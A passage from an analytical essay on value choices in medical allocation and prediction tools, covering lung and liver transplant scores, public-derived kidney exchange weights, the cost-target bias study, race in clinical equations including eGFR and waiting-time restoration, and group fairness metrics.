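|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
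| Distance | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three entries, so for urgency it is the cube root of 8. Dividing each mean by the sum of the means, 3.58, gives the weights. The respondent's answers are slightly inconsistent, because the answers of two and three imply that the third should be six, but the respondent said four. The resulting weights are a compromise between these answers.

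Converting words into ratios is the doubtful step. The survey's scale labelled a 3 "moderate", so a respondent who found urgency moderately more important than distance gave it three times the weight, perhaps without meaning to. In October 2020, staff showed the transplant network's lung committee what the weights meant as exchange rates. According to the minutes (OPTN (2020)), under the old system a patient with one day less to live than another could be at most 1.2 nautical miles farther from the donor and still rank higher. The limit rose to 27.2 miles with the community's weights and 47 with weights from the committee's own answers. One member found this unsettling and said that seeing such numbers beforehand would have changed the answers.

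### Where the committee departed from the survey

The table shows each attribute's share of the score, in per cent.

| Attribute | Old system | Survey | Committee's answers | 2023 score | Since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 18 | 27 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 10 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology | 5 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 4 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past living donor | – | 11 | 9 | 5 | 4.7 |
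| Placement efficiency | 81 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 15 |

The survey column gives equal weight to six groups of respondents. The committee's answers, as Alcorn reports them, add up to only 91%, which makes that column approximate.

The 2023 score departs most from the survey on the two medical forecasts, which have half the points in the score and 37% in the survey. Miller and Alcorn say that respondents wanted about a quarter for each forecast and gave biology about 40%, but neither claim matches Alcorn's figures, which have biology at 18%. One of the forecasts also changed. Respondents had rated survival for one year after transplant, and many complained that this was too short. Committee members agreed that nearly everyone lives that long, and replaced it with survival over five years. This was probably an improvement, but a quarter of the score now depends on something the respondents never rated.

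For other attributes, the committee chose weights based on their simulated effects. Simulations suggested that giving children a weight above 20% would hardly increase their transplant rates, and that a weight above 10% for blood type would overcompensate, leaving patients with types A and AB worse off than those with O and B. The committee chose 20% for children and 5% for blood type. These weights are set to reach an outcome, such as similar access for every blood type, and do not measure how much people care about blood type. That seems a sensible way to use a weight, provided nobody presents the result as the community's verdict.

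Priority for past donors had less support inside the committee. In an informal poll in 2020, 10 of 15 members wanted to drop it altogether, and one asked why giving a kidney should count for more than adopting a child. The final score kept the priority at 5%.

The members' debate about children repeated the argument over whole lives that A and B raised in the intensive care case. Thirteen of the 15 members ranked being under 18 above urgency, and one was comfortable with a 50-year-old losing an offer to a 14-year-old, who had lived so much less. Another wondered how a hospital could justify choosing a 17-year-old over a 19-year-old close to death. The final score keeps a strict cutoff at 18, giving all 20 points to a patient who joins the list before that birthday and none to one who joins just afterwards.

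### Forecast deaths and observed deaths

Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, simulated six versions of the score using patients who were on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. In the simulations, 435 patients died waiting under the old rules, and between 231 and 280 died waiting under the new versions, a fall of 36% to 47%. The version the network adopted had 260 deaths, 40% fewer than under the old rules.

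The version with the fewest deaths gave urgency twice the weight of survival after transplant. The committee preferred equal weights, and Miller and Alcorn report that these did best on a combined measure of survival before and after transplant. The advantage is hard to see in the raw counts, because equal weights led to 29 more deaths on the list than that version and about 14 fewer deaths within two years of transplant, a difference of 0.27 percentage points across 5,100 transplants. The better argument for equal weights is that recipients may gain years beyond the two that the simulation covered.

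The simulation also wrongly allowed patients with blood type O to receive lungs from any donor, when they can receive them only from type O donors. It therefore forecast that type O patients would gain from the new score. But in the first three months under the new score, they had 276 transplants, down from 308 in the three months before, while transplants rose for every other blood type.

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction to how blood type is scored in lung allocation. Blood type had an official weight of 5%, but the rating scale was so flat that a type O patient got only 0.455 of the 5 points. In September 2023 the network rescaled the ratings to give type O the full 5. This increased a type O patient's blood type points elevenfold without changing the published weight, so a reader who checked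 only the table of weights would have missed both the fault and the correction.

After the change, the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29%, though it was still about half the earlier rate for type A. Lyden and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the new ratings had applied from the start, with the same total number of transplants. Type O patients would have had about 58 more transplants and 4.6 fewer deaths, and type A patients about 49 fewer transplants and 4.1 more deaths. Total deaths would have stayed at about 105. Someone who cares only about total deaths has no reason to prefer either set of ratings, so the case for the new ones has to be that a patient's blood type should not decide their chances.

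Results for the whole list have been encouraging. OPTN (2024) reported that in the score's first year, deaths on the waiting list fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years and transplants rose from 281 to 327. A later conference study, summarised in the trade magazine RT (2025), found that 4.1% of patients died or came off the list under the new score, compared with 8.4% under the rules of 2017 to 2023. Both findings compare different periods, and the OPTN/SRTR annual data report for 2024 notes that the supply of donors also grew. An HRSA official told the lung committee that nobody could credit the improvement to the score alone. The results are in the direction forecast, but they do not confirm the size of the forecast effect.

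The gains have also been uneven. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reviewed the early evidence and found better access for short patients and women, with no loss of short-term survival after transplant. Patients with type O blood and highly sensitised patients, whose antibodies rule out most donors, remained at a disadvantage. A patient whose antibodies rule out 99.99% of donors can accept only one donor in 10,000, which at the 2024 rate of transplants means roughly one suitable offer every three years. Extra points can put this patient first when the offer comes but cannot make it come sooner. A specialist in tissue matching told the committee in 2020 that such patients need priority early, because by the time they are desperately ill there may be no donor for them.

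### A change in the weight of distance

Wider sharing means that lungs travel farther. The median distance from donor to transplant hospital rose from 193 nautical miles just before the new score to 417 by the end of 2023, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type*. Organisations that place organs have sometimes skipped patients on the list to get an organ accepted quickly, including for about 15% of lungs in 2024. HRSA linked the rise in skipping to the new score and pressed for distance to be given more weight.

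The lung committee considered this on 17 November 2025, and twelve members voted to leave the score alone and watch the trend, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025). When asked for a fallback, nine chose to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15%, and three abstained. The network's board adopted the fallback three days later as an emergency action, although OPTN (2025) noted in its summary of the board's meeting that skipping was already close to its earlier level. The new weights took effect in May 2026, and HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms they are in use.

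The board cut every other weight by the same proportion, multiplying it by 85/90, but the change does not affect all patients equally. A highly sensitised patient can now get at most 4.7 points for antibodies instead of 5, while another patient who lives near the donor can get up to 15 points for distance instead of 10. People with few compatible donors have the greatest need for lungs from far away. A Cleveland Clinic study, reported by RT, found that more weight on proximity may affect these patients more. The committee's simulations showed only small effects, including slightly fewer transplants for children and the shortest patients, and a rise in waiting-list deaths within the margin of error.

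HRSA's case deserves more credit than its opponents give it. A ranking that staff often skip is not impartial in practice, even if its weights were carefully chosen, and the patients passed over have no chance to object. But an analyst from the national transplant registry warned the committee that the change could make skipping worse by reducing access for short patients and those with type O blood. In its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, OPTN itself expected better compliance but not an end to skipping. The Lung Transplant Foundation objected in *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) that the board had overruled its experts and had not consulted the public first. The public could comment only after the weights took effect, until 3 July 2026.

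### The UK liver score

The British score for allocating livers has a single aim, to gain as many years of life as possible from each organ. NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the Transplant Benefit Score in 2018. Before then, it offered most livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how many days the patient would live over the next five years with this liver, and how many without it. The difference is the patient's score, and the liver is offered first to the patient with the highest score.

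The five-year horizon keeps the goal of maximising years of life from favouring the young, just as it put B ahead of A in the intensive care case. Suppose a 30-year-old would live two more years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 with. Within five years, the younger patient would gain three years and the older patient four, so the older patient gets the liver.

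Age is also an input, and it strongly affects the forecast of survival without a transplant. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, modelled scores from the records of patients assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 were equally ill on standard measures of liver disease. The score's formulas predicted nearly the same median survival after a transplant for both groups, 1,599 days for the older and 1,573 for the younger. Without a transplant, the figures were 263 and 861 days, so the older patients had a higher median benefit score, 1,317 compared with 706. Many of the younger patients would have to become critically ill before they could expect an offer.

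Attia and colleagues acknowledge that fewer patients died on the waiting list in the short term after the score was introduced, and that mortality became more even across ages as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. These results are a substantial defence of the score. If older patients die sooner while waiting, a rule that gives them more livers allocates by need, and someone who wants to save as many lives as possible now should welcome it.

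The critics reply that waiting-list deaths are too narrow a measure, because it counts a death at 30 the same as a death at 70. They also doubt the forecasts. The sickest patients tend to leave the list by getting a transplant, so the records contain little about how long they would have lived without one. Narayanan, Wang, Kapoor and Barocas (2024), in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, trace much of the problem to the score's five-year horizon. Nearly all recipients survive most of the five years, so the score mainly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant.

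The critics seem to be right on this point. A designer may have a good statistical reason to choose five years, since longer forecasts are unreliable, but the choice also affects how younger and older patients are prioritized against each other. The public could accept a policy of treating the most endangered patients first, or one of gaining the most years of life, but describing the first as the second is misleading. The score was still in use when both critiques appeared in 2024.

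### Kidney weights learned from the public

Committees chose the details of the lung and liver scores, but Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to learn weights from ordinary people in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. Two patients can swap donors if each one's donor is compatible with the other. Software searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets are equally large, and the software picks one for reasons unrelated to ethics.

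The researchers first asked one group of people which facts about patients ought to matter. They then showed nearly 300 online participants pairs of patients and asked who should get the kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk little or heavily before falling ill, and was otherwise healthy or had a skin cancer in remission. These three facts make eight profiles, and participants judged all 28 possible pairs.

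To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used a model in which the probability that people choose profile i over profile j is

wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If one profile has a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1, the model predicts that 75% of people will choose the first. The best weights are those whose predictions come closest to the choices people made. The young, healthy light drinker received the highest weight, and the old, heavy drinker with a history of cancer received the lowest.

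In simulated exchanges, the software still maximised the number of transplants and used the weights only to choose between equally large sets. Patients with favoured profiles got kidneys more often, and others less often. Restricting the public's preferences to ties is cautious, because the weights can never reduce the total number of transplants. But a tie-break can still decide whether an individual patient gets a transplant or waits years longer.

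### Whose judgements should count

The lung survey had few respondents. 44% worked in transplant hospitals, and 31% were patients or their relatives. Alcorn warned the committee not to treat it as an opinion poll. The groups disagreed in ways that reflect their work. Staff who recover organs from donors ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Hospital staff were the only group to rank urgency first. Counting the groups equally stops the hospitals from dominating, but it gives a handful of people in a small group the same influence as dozens in a large one.

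Averages can also hide disagreement. When respondents compared urgency with survival after transplant, some patients and hospital staff strongly favored urgency, others strongly favored survival, and the average fell near the middle. A weight based on that average may therefore describe a view that few people hold. A larger sample would estimate the average more precisely, but it would not solve this problem.

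Even with better sampling, a majority can want something unjust. Participants in the kidney study may have given heavy drinkers lower priority because they expected them to survive for less time, or because they thought they deserved less help. The first reason is a medical prediction, which doctors can check and which a survival forecast may already include. The second is blame, and a patient with an addiction could reasonably ask why strangers' disapproval should keep them from getting a kidney. A choice between two profiles cannot separate these reasons, so weights learned from such choices build both into the software.

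Ronald Dworkin argued that a fair count of preferences should leave out "external preferences", which are about what other people should get. Applied strictly, this would discard the whole kidney survey, since the participants were not competing for the kidneys. It would also discard the lung respondents' generosity towards children. A more workable test is whether the people who lose could accept the reason behind the preference, as Scanlon's account requires. Wanting to give children a chance to grow up seems to pass this test, while disapproval of drinkers seems to fail it.

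This suggests letting the public help set weights only after ruling out some considerations. US law already sets some such limits for lungs. Federal rules require the network to address children's particular needs and avoid futile transplants. They also forbid it to use a patient's place of residence except as needed to meet other requirements, such as efficient placement. No survey result could have overturned those rules. Clinicians also have a role because they know how a given weight will affect patients, but their expertise does not settle how many miles should count as much as one day of life.

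Small groups need protection most. About 80% of adult lung candidates have no reported antibodies against donors, so if candidates voted purely in their own interest, this majority would give antibodies no weight. The survey's respondents were more generous, but highly sensitised patients should not have to depend on that generosity.

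## Choosing what a model predicts and whether it sees race

People argued over the weights in the lung score and then published them. Most predictive models learn their weights from past records, so their designers make their value judgements earlier, when they choose what the model predicts and which inputs it uses. Either choice can decide who gets care, even if nobody on the team sees it as an ethical choice. Researchers have documented two American cases unusually well: a care programme that picked patients by predicted cost, and an equation that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function.

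### A programme that predicted cost

Many US health systems offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so they use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used tool. They had data that outside researchers rarely get: the tool's inputs, scores and target, and the patients' later records.

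Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. For anyone above the 55th percentile, it asked the patient's doctor to consider the programme.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score. The score therefore did not measure need equally well in the two groups, and the hospital was offering places to some White patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

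The tool did not use race as an input. The problem was its target, the patient's total medical costs in the following year. It predicted these costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the tool's calibration against costs would have passed it.

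But costs were a biased measure of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that, although all of these patients had insurance, poverty kept some from getting care because they lacked transport or had to work or look after children. Patients' distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors may also have contributed. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

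Cost was an understandable choice. The programme was partly meant to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted costs. This makes the case more worrying, because a competent team following normal practice could easily make the same choice.

### What happens when the target changes

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own that excluded race and differed only in the target they predicted. Avoidable cost means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

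| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those selected. The selected group also accounted for less of the spending, a drawback for a manager who wanted only to cut costs. The choice between the first and last rows depends on what the programme is for, and a better algorithm would not settle it.

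The study's best-known figure is larger. According to the abstract, correcting the bias would raise the percentage of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. They used each patient's race, as well as the patient's actual health that year, which a model would not know when it made its prediction. The figure therefore measures the size of the bias, and a hospital that only retrained its model should expect a smaller change.

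The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the model's target to a combination of health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The study did not test whether the new scores made patients healthier.

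Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the original tool's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. Clinical review is a weak safeguard when doctors start from a list ranked by a biased score.

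The new target, a count of chronic conditions, probably still understates need in groups with poor access to care, because people who seldom see a doctor often have undiagnosed illnesses. Using it also assumes that the sickest patients gain most from a nurse's help, which may be false.

In a 2023 interview with the Commonwealth Fund, Obermeyer said that many of the algorithms in use for this purpose still had the bias. He returned to the industry's progress in June 2026 in an interview with KFF, a health policy organisation, under the title *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

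### Why deleting race does not make a model blind to it

The cost tool had no race field and still put Black patients at a disadvantage. Computer scientists call deleting such fields "fairness through unawareness". It can fail because an address alone often predicts an American's race fairly accurately, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* describes an appointment-scheduling model that used postcode, insurance, employment and past missed visits, and Black patients waited 33% longer than others when it was used.

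The problem grows with the number of inputs. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, warn that machine learning may reconstruct race from proxies even when race is not an input. Medical images are an obvious concern because a scan contains many data points and has no race field to delete. They cite a 2023 article in *Science* on the implications of predicting race from medical images.

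A model that has partly reconstructed race may be more accurate for each group if its target is sound, but if the target is biased, the same ability helps the model reproduce the bias. Adding race as an explicit input would not have fixed the cost tool either, because it could only have improved the prediction of costs, which was already about equally good for both groups. Designers should therefore decide what the model should predict before they debate whether to include race as an input.

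Removing race from a model is also different from removing it from the records. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias only because the hospital recorded patients' race. Ladin and colleagues say that laws in France and the Netherlands against collecting such data make racial disparities harder to study and remedy.

### The case for using race

GUIDE is the consensus of 14 experts in medicine, statistics, law, ethics and related fields, who met five times in 2020 and 2021. At least 75% of the panel supported each of its 31 points. The experts start from the premise that race is a social construct that affects health only indirectly, through racism. Race can still help to predict illness, because a prediction needs only a stable correlation, not a cause. It is correlated with causes that medical records measure badly or not at all, such as poverty, environment and genetic ancestry.

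Leaving race out of a model can make it underestimate risk for a smaller group, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 900 White and 100 Black patients look identical on every other input, but 10% of the White patients and 13.5% of the Black patients will develop diabetes. A model without race gives all of them the average risk, 10.35%. That is nearly right for the White patients but more than three percentage points too low for the Black patients. If doctors offer treatment above 12%, no patient will qualify based on the model's prediction, although every Black patient is over the threshold. The error is larger for each Black patient because the average mostly reflects the larger group.

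The figures in the example follow a real pattern. Among 1.1 million Americans with prediabetes, Black patients had about a 35% higher risk of diabetes than White patients, and a model that didn't use race underestimated their risk. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 31% of that group without race in the model and 51% with it. Underdiagnosis is more common in disadvantaged groups, so bias in the target would tend to hide the extra risk among Black patients rather than create it.

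The panel distinguished two uses of a prediction. A man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy wants an accurate estimate, because both an unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer could harm him. The panel called such uses "non-polar". It allowed race in these models only if race adds information that other obtainable facts do not, and if its effect is statistically robust and large enough to change some decisions. A patient hoping for a scarce drug wants a high score, whether or not it is accurate. For these "polar" uses, the panel said the decision to include race should depend mainly on whether including it reduces disparities. The panel also wanted clinicians to tell patients when a model uses their race.

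More accurate predictions may help patients less than one would expect. Madison Coots and colleagues found that using race to predict cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer brought only a small clinical benefit, as Gotkine (2024) reports in *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions*. One reason is that a better estimate matters only if it moves the patient across a treatment threshold, and the patients it moves tend to be close to that threshold, where the benefits and harms of treatment nearly cancel out. When treatment is rationed, however, a small change in the estimate can deprive someone of a valuable place. This is why race can matter much more in the diabetes programme than in many conversations between a doctor and a patient.

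### The case against using race

The most familiar objection to letting a model see race is the principle that nobody should be treated differently because of their race. Lawyers call this "anticlassification", and it can conflict with "antisubordination", the principle that institutions should not keep disadvantaged groups down. In the diabetes example, anticlassification favours deleting race, while antisubordination favours keeping it. Ladin and colleagues also worry that race in a formula encourages the belief that races differ biologically, and that patients will lose trust, though they concede that they know of no direct evidence for the loss of trust.

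A more practical objection is that race is a crude substitute for the underlying causes of risk. A model usually adjusts its prediction by the same amount for everyone with the same racial label, although people within a racial group differ greatly in income, ancestry and exposure to racism. Hospitals also record race inconsistently. Measuring the causes directly is better where possible. The PREVENT equations for heart disease partly do this. They omit race and include kidney health, diabetes and postcode, and are based on data from 6 million patients, according to Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026). Postcode still carries some information about race, but diabetes is a risk factor that doctors can treat.

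Using race can also make past disadvantage permanent. Suppose Black patients have done worse after an operation because they had it at poorer hospitals. A model that predicts who will benefit could learn this pattern and recommend against the operation for other Black patients, even at a good hospital. Including race could then move a Black patient up the list for prevention by raising their predicted risk of disease, but down the list for treatment by shortening their predicted survival. GUIDE therefore advises developers to consider race separately for each kind of prediction, which seems wiser than a general rule.

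A growing number of specialties and institutions have abandoned race-based clinical tools, though dozens of tools still use race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). But Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, gives hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model.

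### A race term in the kidney equation

Healthy kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood. Doctors use its level to estimate the glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which falls as the kidneys fail. An equation published in 1999 raised the estimate by 21% if the patient was Black. Its developers had found higher creatinine in Black participants and attributed this to greater muscle mass. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls that explanation a misconception without evidence. A later equation raised the estimate for Black patients by 16%, and a version that also used a second blood marker, cystatin C, raised it by only 8%. The smaller adjustment suggests that race had partly been a substitute for something a laboratory could measure.

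The adjustment mattered most at an eGFR of 20, where a patient who is not yet on dialysis can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant. If a patient's estimate were 18 without the race term, a 16% increase would raise it to 20.9, so a Black patient would not qualify and any other patient would. The Black patient would not qualify this way until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.2. If it were falling by three points a year, that would be almost a year after it reached 20, when any other patient would have qualified. Patients could also qualify by starting dialysis, but by then they had lost the earlier time. One forecast that Obayemi and colleagues cite put the median delay at 1.9 years.

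The kidney term fails GUIDE's test for rationing. It lowered the priority of Black patients, who are more than three times as likely as White people to suffer kidney failure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some specialists defended the term on grounds of accuracy, which is a legitimate concern when a doctor uses the estimate to plan treatment. Ladin and colleagues complain that developers who removed race from several well-known tools, including the kidney equation, did not always show that the new versions were well calibrated for each group. That is a reason to test the new equation, but it hardly justifies making Black patients wait longer.

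A joint task force of US kidney organisations recommended removing race in 2021. Two separate transplant policies followed, and published accounts often confuse their dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2022 | The national transplant network (OPTN) banned equations that include race |
| 5 December 2022 | Its board approved the restoration of lost waiting time |
| 5 January 2023 | The order to restore time took effect |
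| 3 January 2024 | Deadline for hospitals to review everyone already on their lists |

UNOS, the network's contractor, announced the board's vote and the January 2023 date in *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. The other details come from *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues), a set of slides from the national transplant registry. *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, one of the hospitals behind the main study, wrongly dates the order to December 2023.

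### Giving back lost time

Removing race from the equation helped people whose kidneys were still failing, but it did not restore the waiting time that others had already lost. The January 2023 order addressed this by requiring hospitals to find a patient's old test result that was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or below without it. The network then moved the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test.

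Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main national evaluation in March 2026, and HealthDay (2026) summarises its results. The study covered 181,314 kidney candidates, 31.1% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra time. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. The order was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, while the change among all others was 0.6 and not statistically significant. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of those who received time had a transplant during the study.

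The researchers used an interrupted time series, a design for judging a policy that starts everywhere at once and so leaves no untouched group for comparison. They measure the outcome at regular intervals, fit a trend to the period before the policy, and ask whether the later figures depart from it. In its simplest form the model is:

rate = a + b × (months since the study began) + c × (0 before the policy, 1 after) + d × (months since the policy)

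Here a and b describe the old trend, c is the jump when the policy began, and d is the change in slope afterwards. The 5.3 extra transplants are an estimate of c.

The design assumes that the old trend would have continued, so anything else that changed at about the same time can distort the result. The other candidates provide a partial check, because a general rise in transplants should have shown up among them too. Living-donor transplants provide another, since they do not depend on a place in the queue. HCPLive, a medical news site, reports that deceased-donor transplants rose among Black candidates while living-donor transplants did not change significantly, as one would expect if the extra waiting time was responsible.

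The baseline is less reassuring because the data begin in January 2022, only a year before the order, and the ban on race-based equations fell in the middle of that year. Hospitals also submitted the changes gradually, whereas the model is designed to detect a sudden jump. The registry's analysis by Lyden, Miller and colleagues, which used different methods and 14 months of data on either side of the order, also found that transplants rose for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. It found no apparent difference between the groups in the trend in waiting-list deaths.

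After the initial jump, transplant rates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive, in *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, that rates had flattened because the policy had made up for a historical disadvantage, and that getting onto the list remained the challenge. He is surely right that a one-time correction cannot keep raising the rate. But the rate fell equally among other candidates, so something that affected everyone probably contributed.

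Some physicians took the results as proof that helping Black candidates had not hurt anyone else. Khazanchi was more careful, telling Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, that more kidneys became available in those years. With a fixed supply, 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 Black candidates would have meant roughly 2.4 fewer per 1,000 among the others, who are more than twice as numerous. The growing supply may have hidden such a loss. Even if it did, the order of candidates is still fair, because the people who moved down had been ahead only because of the faulty equation.

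### Separating the two policies

The figure of 5.3 extra transplants estimates the effect of restoring waiting time. The effect of removing race from the equation is harder to isolate. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the two years before the ban with the two years after it. Black patients' share of kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Their chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing, measured over one year on either side of the ban, rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. But Li repeatedly warns that the later period includes the restoration of waiting time, so these gains reflect both policies and perhaps other changes. Asian candidates' chance of a transplant rose by about as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%, although the old equation had not raised their estimates of kidney function.

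The share of newly listed Black candidates who had not yet started dialysis rose from 25.4% before the ban to 28.6% afterwards. This is a more specific sign that removing the race term had an effect, because removing it should let patients qualify earlier in their illness. Restored waiting time is a less likely explanation, since it mainly changes the position of people already on the list. The increase is modest, and without a comparison group it is suggestive at best.

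### Patients without old records

To receive the remedy, patients needed a record of a qualifying laboratory result. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whom the network had identified as candidates for extra waiting time. Only 109 received any. The hospital could not find a qualifying result for another 104, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Those who received time gained between one month and 21 years, and 27 of them had a transplant by July 2024. At two other hospitals, 26% and 54% of the candidates received time.

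A patient may have lost time even if no records show it. Blood tests may be scattered among emergency departments, private laboratories and family doctors, and some clinics have reportedly erased their old race-based results. A hospital that searches harder, or helps patients request their records, can restore more time under the same national rule. Other patients have no old tests to find, because they first learned of their kidney disease when they needed emergency dialysis. Khazanchi told Oza that the policy inherently favours people who had consistent care, and that some inequities may be getting a little worse. Old blood tests can show when kidneys failed only for people who were seeing a doctor at the time, just as medical spending shows illness only in people who can get treatment.

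## Fairness measures across patient groups and the cost of enforcing them

Even a model with a sound target can work less well for some patients, for example because its training records included few people like them. Computer scientists have devised dozens of measures for comparing a model's results across groups, and several methods for closing the gaps. Each measure reflects a different view of what impartiality between groups requires. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, no realistic tool can satisfy all the measures. Closing a gap also has drawbacks, and sometimes it makes results worse for one group without improving them for any other.

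### The measures and the ideas behind them

Most of the measures use four counts for each group: ill patients the tool flags (true positives, TP), healthy patients it flags (false positives, FP), ill patients it misses (false negatives, FN) and healthy patients it does not flag (true negatives, TN). N is the number of patients in the group.

| Measure | What it compares between groups | Formula |
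|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of patients flagged | (TP + FP) / N |
| Equal sensitivity | Share of ill patients flagged | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) |
| Equal predictive value | Share of flagged patients who are ill | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Calibration within groups | Observed risk at each score s | (ill patients with score s) / (all patients with score s) = s |
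| Net benefit by group | Good done minus harm done, per patient | (TP − w × FP) / N |

In the last row, w is the harm of acting needlessly as a fraction of the benefit of acting on a real case. If t is the lowest risk at which a doctor would act, then w = t / (1 − t). A doctor with a threshold of 20% accepts four needless interventions for each useful one, so w is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

Demographic parity rests on the idea that a person's group should not affect their chance of getting help. This makes sense if the groups have equal need, or if nobody trusts the records of who is ill. But if a disease is twice as common in one group, a perfect tool would flag its members twice as often and so violate demographic parity. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) note this problem in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review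 in The Lancet Digital Health, and prefer a version that compares only patients who are alike in legitimate respects, such as their other illnesses.

Equal sensitivity requires a tool to find the same share of ill people in every group, on the view that illness gives a person a claim to care. This measure does not cover healthy people, who may undergo needless scans or biopsies if the tool wrongly flags them. Equalised odds covers them by also requiring equal false positive rates.

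Equal predictive value means that a flag is equally strong evidence of illness whichever group the patient belongs to. Calibration within groups extends this to every score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that without calibration, a doctor has an incentive to treat patients with the same score differently according to their group. A diabetes model that leaves out race can be miscalibrated. In an example from *Designing equitable algorithms*, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening test from which they could expect to benefit, and about 9% of White patients would have a test that they could expect to leave them worse off.

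Two further measures concern individuals. Individual fairness requires similar patients to get similar scores:

difference between two patients' scores ≤ distance between the patients

Someone has to define the distance, and this brings back the old problem of deciding which cases are alike. Two patients with the same blood pressure may be similar to a cardiologist and very different to a social worker if one of them lives alone. Counterfactual fairness requires a patient's score to stay the same if the patient had belonged to another group:

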